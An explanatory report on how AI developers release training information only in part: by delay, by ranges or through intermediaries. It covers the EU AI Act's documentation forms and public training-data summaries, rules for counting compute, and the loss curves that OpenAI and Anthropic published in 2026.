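# Partial disclosure of AI training information: delays, ranges and trusted intermediaries

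## What developers withhold, and three ways to release part of it

A large AI model gets its abilities from training. The developer runs an enormous amount of text and other data through the model, adjusting its internal numbers slightly at each step to improve its predictions. Training information means the facts about this process: the computing power, data and methods used, and the cost. Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable today, keep most of these facts secret.

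Regulators need training information to decide whether a law covers a given model. Researchers want it to learn how fast capabilities are rising, and whether more hardware or better methods explain the rise. The public has an interest in knowing whether a company did what it promised. Full publication would serve all of these groups, but it would also let competitors use some of the developer's work. A developer can instead publish the information late, publish only approximate information, or open its records to an outside body that publishes a conclusion.

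### The kinds of training information

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares a chip's performance to the speed of a car and compute to the distance travelled. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) records that the Israeli company AI21 Labs reported training compute of 6×10^23 FLOP in 2024.

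The parameter count is the number of internal values that training adjusts. The open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has 32 billion of them. Developers measure the amount of training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The source of the data might be a licensed newspaper archive or pages copied from the open web.

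Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text that the developer held back from it, so lower is better. OpenAI recently published this measure for 13 of its models, using a held-out sample of its own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out whatever a model learns in later stages.

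Cost depends mostly on how many chips are used and for how long. Renting ten thousand chips for ninety days at $2 an hour each costs about $43 million. Methods are the design of the model, the order of the training stages, the code and the many small decisions about data, such as a rule for deleting duplicate web pages.

### How disclosure shrank, and why

Frontier developers used to publish many of these facts. In 2020 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. Other developers also began to withhold such information. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, which Stanford HAI attributes at least partly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosing the number for several of their largest models.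 Developers released 95 notable models in 2025, 80 of them without training code.

Companies averaged 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what they disclose. Training data and training compute were among the topics they disclosed least about. The 2025 fall may be partly due to changes in the index, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators that year and scored several companies for the first time. Like-for-like cases are better evidence. AI21 Labs disclosed its compute in 2024 but not in 2025, though it was still one of the top scorers. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta issued no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 and that Google was late with the documents for Gemini 2.5. IBM, however, scored 95, so companies can choose to disclose, though this is perhaps easier for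 one that sells mainly to other businesses and does not lead the field in capability.

In 2023 OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for withholding training details. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, examines the commercial concern item by item. A competitor could use the dates of a training run to guess the release date and try to beat it. The amount of compute gives an idea of costs. A dataset may be valuable because rivals do not know it exists. Belfield also notes an allegation of a less flattering reason for secrecy, that openness about data could supply evidence for copyright lawsuits. Disclosure can also create security risks, since details of how a company guards its data centre can help an attacker. Publishing a method can enable misuse, because it reaches everyone, including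 people who would use it to build a model without safeguards.

These reasons apply to some training information better than to others. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold methods but a weak reason to withhold a parameter count. Security justifies withholding details of locks and networks. Developers usually withhold compute figures for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and Anthropic accepted some competitive disadvantage when it disclosed that most of its 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

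### Delay, coarsening and intermediaries

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they manage the risks of their models, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They agreed that even in those cases they should share more detail with trusted actors, such as their home governments. They did not specify how much to release, to whom or when.

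Delayed disclosure means publishing a fact only after some time has passed. The fact can be exact because its age provides the protection. If the developer fixes the date in advance, outsiders can tell a document delayed by policy from one that is simply late, like Google's.

Coarsened disclosure means publishing a range, a bound or a rounded figure in place of the exact value. AI21 Labs did this in 2024 for its environmental figures. Its range for energy use, 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours, is good enough for most purposes, but its range for carbon emissions, 2 to 300 tonnes, hardly narrows down the true figure. Developers can also publish a ratio instead of an absolute value. The GPT-4 report plots loss against compute to show that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, but it rescales the compute axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1. The fitted curve has the form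 L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss, C is compute and the other letters are constants. Rescaling C changes a but not b or c, so a reader can estimate from the chart how steeply loss falls with compute without learning how much compute GPT-4 took.

An intermediary is a body that sees confidential information and publishes only conclusions, summaries or totals. A financial auditor, for example, reads a company's books and publishes an opinion on the accounts. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to show further technical details to third parties who could advise it on what to disclose, but such advice helps the public only if the advisers may publish something.

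Real schemes combine these methods. Belfield suggests that a company could tell the public whether its security is sufficient and tell the government which level it has reached on a standard security scale. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publishes summary figures, including some on how the company allocates compute, and describes a plan to embed outside evaluators who would monitor the same figures from inside the company.

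Structured transparency means designing an information flow so that a recipient learns the answer to an agreed question and nothing more. For example, a shop can use an app to confirm that a customer is over eighteen without seeing the customer's name or birthday.

### Two tests, tried on an invented model

Whether a partial release is worth having depends on its accountability value and its replication value. Accountability value is how much a disclosed fact helps outsiders check a claim, apply a rule or notice a danger. It depends on who needs the fact, how precisely and how soon. Government evaluators who want staff ready for the end of a training run need a fairly exact date in advance, while an economist studying ten years of spending can wait. Some facts are more useful in combination. Belfield observes that training time, compute, dataset size and expected capability should be in proportion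 to one another, so someone who has all four can notice when one does not fit.

Replication value is how far a fact helps another developer reach the same capability sooner or more cheaply. It depends on what a competent rival could do with the fact that it could not do before. A rival can already estimate some of what a developer withholds. Stanford HAI explains that when a developer gives no compute figure, the research group Epoch AI estimates one from the hardware and how the developer used it, or from the model's design and data. If neither is available, it uses test scores. A rival can make the same estimates, probably with better-informed staff.

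Suppose a developer has released a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, and a hypothetical law places duties on the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The developer could release its compute figure in four ways.

| Release | What the regulator learns | What researchers and the public learn | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3×10^25 FLOP", at launch | The model is under the limit, at less than a third of it | An exact point for studying trends | A good estimate of the cost of the training run |
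| "Between 10^25 and 10^26", at launch | The model is under the limit, by an unknown margin | The rough scale of the model | A tenfold range of costs, which it could perhaps have estimated anyway |
| "3×10^25 FLOP", a year late | Nothing at launch; later, a way to check old statements | An exact point, a year behind | What a year-old model cost |
| Auditor's statement: "below 10^26" | The model is under the limit, if the auditor is right | That the law's duties do not apply | An upper bound on cost |

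The cost is simple to estimate. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can plausibly perform 4×10^14 useful operations a second in a large training run. At that speed, 3×10^25 operations take 7.5×10^10 chip-seconds, or about 21 million chip-hours, which cost around $42 million at $2 an hour. If the rival knows only the range, its estimate is anywhere from $14 million to $140 million. Neither estimate is the cost of catching up, because training compute, as most people count it, covers only the final run and not the experiments before it.

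The range is as useful to the regulator as the exact figure, but only because one end of it is the legal limit. If the limit were 5×10^25, nobody could tell from the range whether the model exceeded it. Reporting a range instead of an exact figure loses little accountability value when the developer, or preferably the regulator, sets the ranges to match the rules people want to apply.

Delay works less well for a duty that begins at launch, though it may suit researchers and does make the figure less valuable to a rival. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which these improvements were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer starting a year later could match the invented model with about 1.2×10^25 FLOP, and progress has probably quickened since.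 The old figure would then be a poor guide to how much compute a rival needs. But a delay protects a developer only against rivals who are close behind, because one that is two years behind could still benefit from last year's methods.

The auditor's statement reveals the least, but it can be ambiguous because there is no agreed standard for what counts as training compute. Estimates commonly cover only the final pretraining run, while under the European Union's AI Act the total includes all compute used to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. If the invented developer spent 3×10^25 FLOP on pretraining and another 8×10^25 on later stages, the model is below 10^26 if only pretraining counts and above it if the later stages count too. Two honest auditors could therefore sign opposite statements, so a reader needs to know which definition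 the auditor used.

In all four cases the rival learns something about scale and very little about method. Training a model of standard design, in which every parameter works on every token, takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. A total of 3×10^25 FLOP therefore fixes only the product of parameters and tokens, at about 5×10^24. That is consistent with a model of 250 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion, or 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion. The total also contains no information about which documents were in the data, what order the model saw them in or how the later stages went.

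Those choices can matter a great deal. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, which Stanford HAI attributes to the pruning, deduplication and curation of its data. The comparison covers only those benchmarks, and it is of size, not compute. Still, a rival who knew only the sizes of the two models would not know what made the smaller one good. Totals for a whole company reveal even less about method. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. That figure is useful for tracking the industry, but not for working out how to train a model.

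Publishing even a total can help a rival. Suppose a rival needed 3×10^26 FLOP to reach the capability that the invented model reached with a tenth of that. The rival learns from the published figure that there is a method that uses far less compute, which may be reason enough to move researchers onto the problem or to hire someone who knows the answer. A rival can also combine a total with other disclosures. If the developer publishes its exact compute and later mentions elsewhere that the model has 250 billion parameters, a rival can divide the compute by six and then by the parameter count to get the 20 trillion tokens that the developer never meant to disclose.

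## The EU forms: ranges for the public, figures for the regulator

The European Union has written coarsened disclosure into law. Its AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) in Europe. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) roughly define these as models that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or make images or video from a text prompt. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it adequately secure.

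Two forms from July 2025 set out what developers should record about how they made a model. The Model Documentation Form is for regulators and companies that build products on the model, while the public summary of training content is for everyone. The exact figures go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that carries out the Act, and most other readers get ranges or nothing.

### The Model Documentation Form

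The *Model Documentation Form* comes with a voluntary code of practice. The AI Act itself requires developers to document their models, so those that have not signed the code must meet this duty in some other way. Ticked boxes on the form show who may receive the answer to each item: the AI Office, member states' authorities, or downstream companies, which build products on the model.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
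|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Size of the training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | Nothing |
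| Training time | Days and chip-days, at least one significant figure | One of four ranges | Nothing |

The form has no column for the public. Its parameter ranges are 1 to 500 million, 500 million to 5 billion, 5 to 15 billion, 15 to 50 billion, 50 to 100 billion, 100 to 500 billion, 500 billion to 1 trillion, and over 1 trillion. Its training time ranges are under one month, one to three months, three to six months, and over six months.

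Regulators can also get short written answers, such as a description of the training process in about 400 words and the reasons for the main design choices in about 200. These could reveal more about method than any of the numbers, but the form's sample answer gives a standard optimiser and the number of passes over the training data, which would not teach a competent rival much.

Energy is an exception, because national authorities get the same precise figure as the AI Office. The invented model from the previous section took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, or about 21 million chip-hours. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, training used about 29,000 megawatt-hours. An official who sees that figure and guesses the type of chip can estimate the compute, probably to within a factor of two, although the compute line on the same form gives only "10^25".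 This does little harm because national authorities have to keep the figures confidential, but putting the precise energy figure on a public form would defeat the purpose of giving compute as a range.

### When the AI Office may ask, and what Article 78 requires

Developers give downstream companies the information in their column without waiting for a request. They keep the regulators' columns until the AI Office asks for them, either on its own initiative or because a national authority has asked it to. The office must state its legal basis and purpose, and it may request only the items that are "strictly necessary" for its tasks at that moment. These conditions are in the code's transparency chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page reproduces. A developer that has signed the code must keep the documentation up to date and keep old versions until ten years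 after the model went on the market.

Article 78 of the Act requires anyone who receives information from the form to respect its confidentiality, especially where it contains trade secrets or intellectual property, and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission applies the same article to everything it obtains while supervising and investigating developers.

So the AI Office does not automatically build a series of compute figures across companies, and neither the form nor the code requires it to publish totals or conclusions from what it collects. It is therefore more a confidential reader of training information than an intermediary. However, a developer whose model meets or will meet the 10^25 threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, without being asked.

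### The public summary

The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content on the European Commission's template. The template, published in *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), has no line for compute, parameters or energy. The developer ticks one of three boxes to show the amount of each kind of data.

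| Kind of data | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

The Commission calls these ranges very broad. The middle range for text spans a factor of 10,000. Leading models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, so they all fall in the top range, but so do some very small models. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. Training it took about 1.3×10^23 FLOP, just enough to make it a general-purpose model under the Act, yet its developer would tick the same box as the developer of a frontier model.

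The rest of the template is more demanding. Developers must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. They must also describe what they copied from the web and list the top 10% of the domains they used, ranked by how much content each supplied. Small companies can list just the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For licensed data, developers need only say that licences exist and what kinds of data they cover. The Commission chose these levels of detail to protect trade secrets, and it does not ask for the exact mix of sources. It recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they used content from a particular site.

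### What counts as training compute

The meaning of a compute range depends on which operations are counted. For most models, the Commission counts only the operations that directly update the parameters. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, it uses the broader total described in the previous section. That total includes the compute used to generate artificial data that is later discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers may leave out evaluations, failed experiments, exploratory research, artificial data that is publicly available, and the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate.

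Developers can estimate the total in two ways. One is to multiply the parameters by the tokens by six, as in the previous section. The other starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of a chip and U the average share of that speed in use. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 370,000 hours of H100 time. At half of peak speed, the training compute is about 6.5×10^23 FLOP. If the chips ran at 40% of peak, it would be about 5.3×10^23 FLOP.

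The guidelines allow such differences, since they accept any estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. A reported figure of 2.4×10^25 FLOP could therefore stand for anything from 1.7×10^25 to 3.1×10^25, and the second significant figure on the AI Office's copy means little. The margin matters more near the threshold, where a developer that reports 8×10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25.

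The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, has published its own counting rules in an *Issue Brief*. It recommends leaving out discarded versions of a model. It also recommends leaving out recomputation, in which chips repeat some calculations to save memory, because the extra operations do not make the model more capable. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) object that these rules create loopholes, since a developer that wants to look small can move work into activities that do not count. They propose counting everything a developer spends on a project, except work done purely to reduce risk and free resources made by others.

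| Activity | Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation to save memory | May leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Discarded experiments and versions | May leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Training a teacher model | May leave out | No explicit rule | Count, unless others released it openly |
| Non-public artificial data, generated and then discarded | Count | No explicit rule | Count |
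| Safety testing | May leave out | No explicit rule | Leave out if it only reduces risk |
| Error allowed | 30% | Approximations that change the total by under 5% | Reasonable estimates, with reasons given |

The two sides disagree about what the number is for. The Forum wants a proxy for what the finished model can do, while Casper and colleagues want a figure that companies cannot manipulate. The Forum has the better case on recomputation, but the choice makes little difference to the total. The repeated step is normally about a third of the work of training, so including it would raise the total by a third at most.

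Teacher models can make a far larger difference. Casper and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million for its model V3, but left out the cost of R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned. DeepSeek had not published R1's cost, so Casper and colleagues' conclusion that the true total was much higher is an inference, but a reported total can omit a teacher's cost in this way. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 10^26 FLOP and then uses 9×10^24 to train a smaller model to imitate it. Under the Commission's rules, the smaller model took 9×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. Under Casper and colleagues' rules, which include the teacher's compute, it took 1.09×10^26, which is two tenfold ranges higher.

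The Commission can partly guard against this by designating a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds. The teacher may also be covered even if the developer never releases it, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). Casper and colleagues would also require an itemised account, so that a reader who prefers another definition can recalculate the total. The EU form goes part of the way, with a box where the developer explains its method of measurement, but only regulators can see the explanation.

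### The arithmetic of tenfold ranges

National authorities learn a model's compute only to its order of magnitude. If they take the logarithmic midpoint of the range from 10^25 to 10^26, about 3.2×10^25, as their estimate, it will be wrong by a factor of 3.2 at most. If the true values are spread evenly over the logarithmic scale, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 1/√12, or 0.29, of a power of ten, which is a factor of about 1.9. An estimate using the midpoint of the middle text range in the public summary could be wrong by a factor of 100.

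A tenfold range is slow to show growth at a single company. If the compute used for leading models grows 4.4-fold a year, it takes log 10 / log 4.4 = 1.55 years to cross a range, so a developer could report the same range for about 19 months while its compute grew nearly tenfold.

The errors partly cancel across several models. Suppose an analyst has only the ranges for nine models released half a year apart, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the midpoints. The squared distances of the release dates from their average add up to 15, so the standard error of the slope is 0.29/√15, or about 0.075 powers of ten a year. If true growth is 4.4-fold a year, or 0.643 powers of ten, the analyst would estimate roughly 3.7-fold to 5.2-fold at one standard error and 3.1-fold to 6.2-fold at two, which is precise enough to tell fast growth from slow.

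This calculation assumes that the rounding errors are independent, which is not quite true when growth is steady. If each later model was exactly on trend, the fitted growth would be 4.0-fold if the first model took 2×10^24 FLOP and 5.0-fold if it took 3.2×10^24. Both results are inside the band, but more frequent reports would reduce the error more slowly than the formula implies.

As with the invented model, a range is most useful to a regulator when its edges are legal thresholds. The EU thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 are powers of ten, as is the 10^26 in American rules, so an order of magnitude can show which side of a threshold a model is on, but only if the developer rounds down. A developer that rounds to the nearest power of ten would write "10^25" for both 4×10^24 and 2×10^25, although only the larger is over the threshold. The example on the form does not settle which kind of rounding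 to use. The 30% margin also makes the edges uncertain, because a model with an estimate between 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 could actually be on the other side of 10^25. That interval covers 27% of a power of ten on a log scale, so if models are evenly spread on that scale, about a quarter of all reports will be too close to an edge to tell which side the model is on.

The parameter ranges are less useful, because one of them runs from 500 million to 5 billion. One recital of the Act describes general-purpose models as having at least a billion parameters, and that range doesn't show whether a model has that many.

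Repeated reports also reveal more than single ones. Suppose a developer reports a range of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for one model and 10^26 to 10^27 for its successor half a year later. If compute grows 4.4-fold a year, it rises about 2.1-fold between the two models. The earlier model must then have taken between 4.8×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and the later one between 10^26 and 2.1×10^26, so each tenfold range shrinks to about a twofold one. With monthly reports on a growing total, the month in which the range changed would give the total at that point to within about 13%. A regulator wants to know when the total crosses a legal threshold, because new duties begin there, but a crossing with no legal meaning mainly informs rivals.

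### What developers have published

The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. During that year the leading companies published very little about their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral published only brief passages that fell far short of the template.

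In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, supported by Mozilla, searched for all available summaries for their paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document with a similar layout.

They turned the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives its name and whether it gives contact details. An evaluator scored each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and weighted it by importance, and a colleague verified the result. They then averaged the results into two scores, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can access and understand it).

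Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Bria 3.2, an image model, scored 87.0% and 94.7%, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 scored 82.5% and 86.0%, and the Polish model Bielik scored 88.0% and 71.1%. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33.3% and 24.5%. Where the template asks about training data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

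The scores measure how well a developer filled in the form. The evaluators could not compare the answers with the training data, and they skipped checks that did not apply, so a developer with simple data can score well while revealing little. Bria used only licensed data, about which the template asks few questions. Still, small teams with modest budgets completed the form properly, and Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that well-funded companies could do the same.

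Those companies began to publish as enforcement approached. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. The researchers' institute had found 39 summaries by 7 August, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Their average grades were around C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated versions they had used. No developer had listed the websites it crawled.

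OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical. OpenAI ticked the highest size range for text, images, audio and video. Under the heading for domain names, it listed types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources, but named no domains. It added a third box, "Other", to the template's yes and no boxes for whether it had licensed data from copyright holders. OpenAI did disclose that it trains on ChatGPT conversations, subject to users' settings, and that three earlier families of GPT models generated some of the data. Kieran Maynard, who collected the filed summaries, found that the kinds of data developers tick distinguish them better than the size ranges do.

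By early December 2026 the count had risen to 80 summaries, with 46 models apparently lacking one, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker. The tracker gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. The French developer Pleias has the top grade on both. Four of IBM's Granite models are listed as lacking a summary, although IBM scored highly on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and some may exist but be hard to find, because there is no official register.

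### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models and restrict their sale, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the companies included developers that had published no summary. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and risks a fine if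 it ignores that too.

On 11 September, a Commission spokesman also raised the possibility of recalling models, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The spokesman was answering a question about incidents with OpenAI's agents, not about missing paperwork. A vague summary is harder to act against than a missing one. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and demand corrections, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

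### How the scheme does on the two tests

The form has high accountability value when the AI Office holds it. The figures for compute, chip-days, energy, parameters and tokens have to agree with one another, so a developer that understated one would have to falsify the others to match. For example, a claim of 3×10^25 FLOP on H100s implies about 870,000 chip-days. The form's replication value is low as long as Article 78 holds, because rivals never see the figures. But the public has to trust that the office asked for the form and read it carefully.

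The size ranges in the public summary are of almost no use to rivals or anyone else. The list of domain names is a harder case, because copyright holders need it to find out whether a developer used their work, but a rival could use it to decide what to crawl. The Commission weighed those interests and asked for the top 10% of names. Leading developers have so far withheld the names, which are the most useful part of the summary.

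Compute would be easier to publish. Developers who use the form already prepare its order of magnitude for national authorities, and they are free to release it. A rival would learn little that it could not already estimate, as with the invented model. After a few years of reports, researchers would have a usable growth rate, and anyone could see which models were over 10^25 FLOP, provided that developers rounded down and counted operations the same way. Anthropic gives a one-sided range, an upper bound, for most of its 2026 models.

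## OpenAI and Anthropic publish loss curves and an upper bound on compute

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave an upper bound on compute at the end of a twelve-day exchange with OpenAI, in which both companies also published their pretraining loss curves. Developers almost never disclose pretraining loss, and no law required the two companies to. Outsiders could use the figures to follow the pace of progress, but not to learn the data and methods behind it.

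### What each company published

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased internal model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should adopt loss as a common measure of progress and use it in shared safety standards. He wanted them to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until they got better at understanding and monitoring their models.

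Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He called OpenAI's release a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own curve "in kind", though he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to the most capable system that Anthropic uses internally. The same day, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

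Both curves include models that the public cannot use. Outsiders could not have learned from a list of released products that either company had gone further than those products.

### How to read a loss figure

OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The developer gives the model a piece of text and looks up the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. It does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

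L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

If a model assigns the correct token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 in three places, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the loss L. Perplexity is e^L, here about 2.15. Its inverse, about 46%, is the geometric mean of the three probabilities and is easier to picture than the loss.

Aubard (2026) gives several of Pachocki's figures in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, and Faisal gives those for the models in between. The last column below converts these figures into the same kind of average probability.

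| Model | Loss | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| An unnamed recent model | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range that Pachocki extrapolates to | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The steps look small, but the model at 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects more such changes between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know which abilities will appear there. Loss is still useful to track because it remains informative for longer than many benchmarks. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that many benchmarks have become obsolete while loss has kept falling.

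### What a private test set hides

OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and Anthropic used its own data and its own units. Kaplan warns that readers can therefore compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. The charts don't show whether Anthropic's latest model is well ahead of OpenAI's or well behind it.

If OpenAI switched from natural logarithms to bits, every loss and every yearly fall in loss would be multiplied by 1.44, so the ratio of the fall in a fast period to the fall in a slow one would stay the same. Changing the test data could change that ratio, because loss falls sooner on some kinds of text than on others.

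The curves also give no compute figure for any model, and nobody can calculate one from the loss alone. Section one gave a common formula relating loss to compute, L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. According to Aubard, Pachocki acknowledges that the floor for OpenAI's test data is unknown. Suppose b is −0.1 and loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76 with no change in methods. The fall would take about 95 times as much compute if the floor is 0.5, and about 275,000 times as much if it is 0.7. Methods did change, so the true multiple could be far below both.

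Better data may explain much of a fall in loss. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better model recipes. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about a million times less than a frontier model, so the proportions may be different at the frontier. They compared models by test scores instead of loss on a fixed sample, because a model has lower loss on text that resembles its training data, which makes the comparison unfair when models are trained on different data. OpenAI's curve has this problem too, since its training data has surely changed since 2022.

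### The tokenizer problem

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. One tokenizer might treat a common phrase of code as a single token while another cuts it into three. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is cut into.

Suppose a file of code has 1,000 tokens and a model's losses on them add up to 910, an average of 0.91. A new tokenizer with a larger vocabulary cuts the same file into 950 tokens. If the next model is exactly as good at predicting the whole file, its losses still add up to 910, but the average rises to 0.96, so the model appears to have got worse. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) objects to using loss as a limit partly because this effect could put two equally capable models on different sides of it.

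GPT-4o's tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary of GPT-4's. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this change. If it doesn't, and the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.903 would be about 0.86 when measured per GPT-4 token. The loss, which looks flat after GPT-4, would then have fallen by about 0.05.

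The same mistake could not easily explain the much larger fall in 2026. A new tokenizer would have to split the code into 18% more tokens to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 without any improvement in the model. OpenAI's last known tokenizer change was to a larger vocabulary, which normally produces fewer tokens.

Developers can solve the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes in the text. This would reveal nothing about how they trained the model.

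### METR's analysis of the acceleration

Two days after OpenAI's release, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, published an analysis of the 13 figures. They plotted loss against each model's release date and fitted two straight lines, leaving the internal model out of the fit. The lines meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

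At the faster rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, a drop that would take more than five years at the earlier rate. Regulators who plan around the earlier trend would have much less time than they expected.

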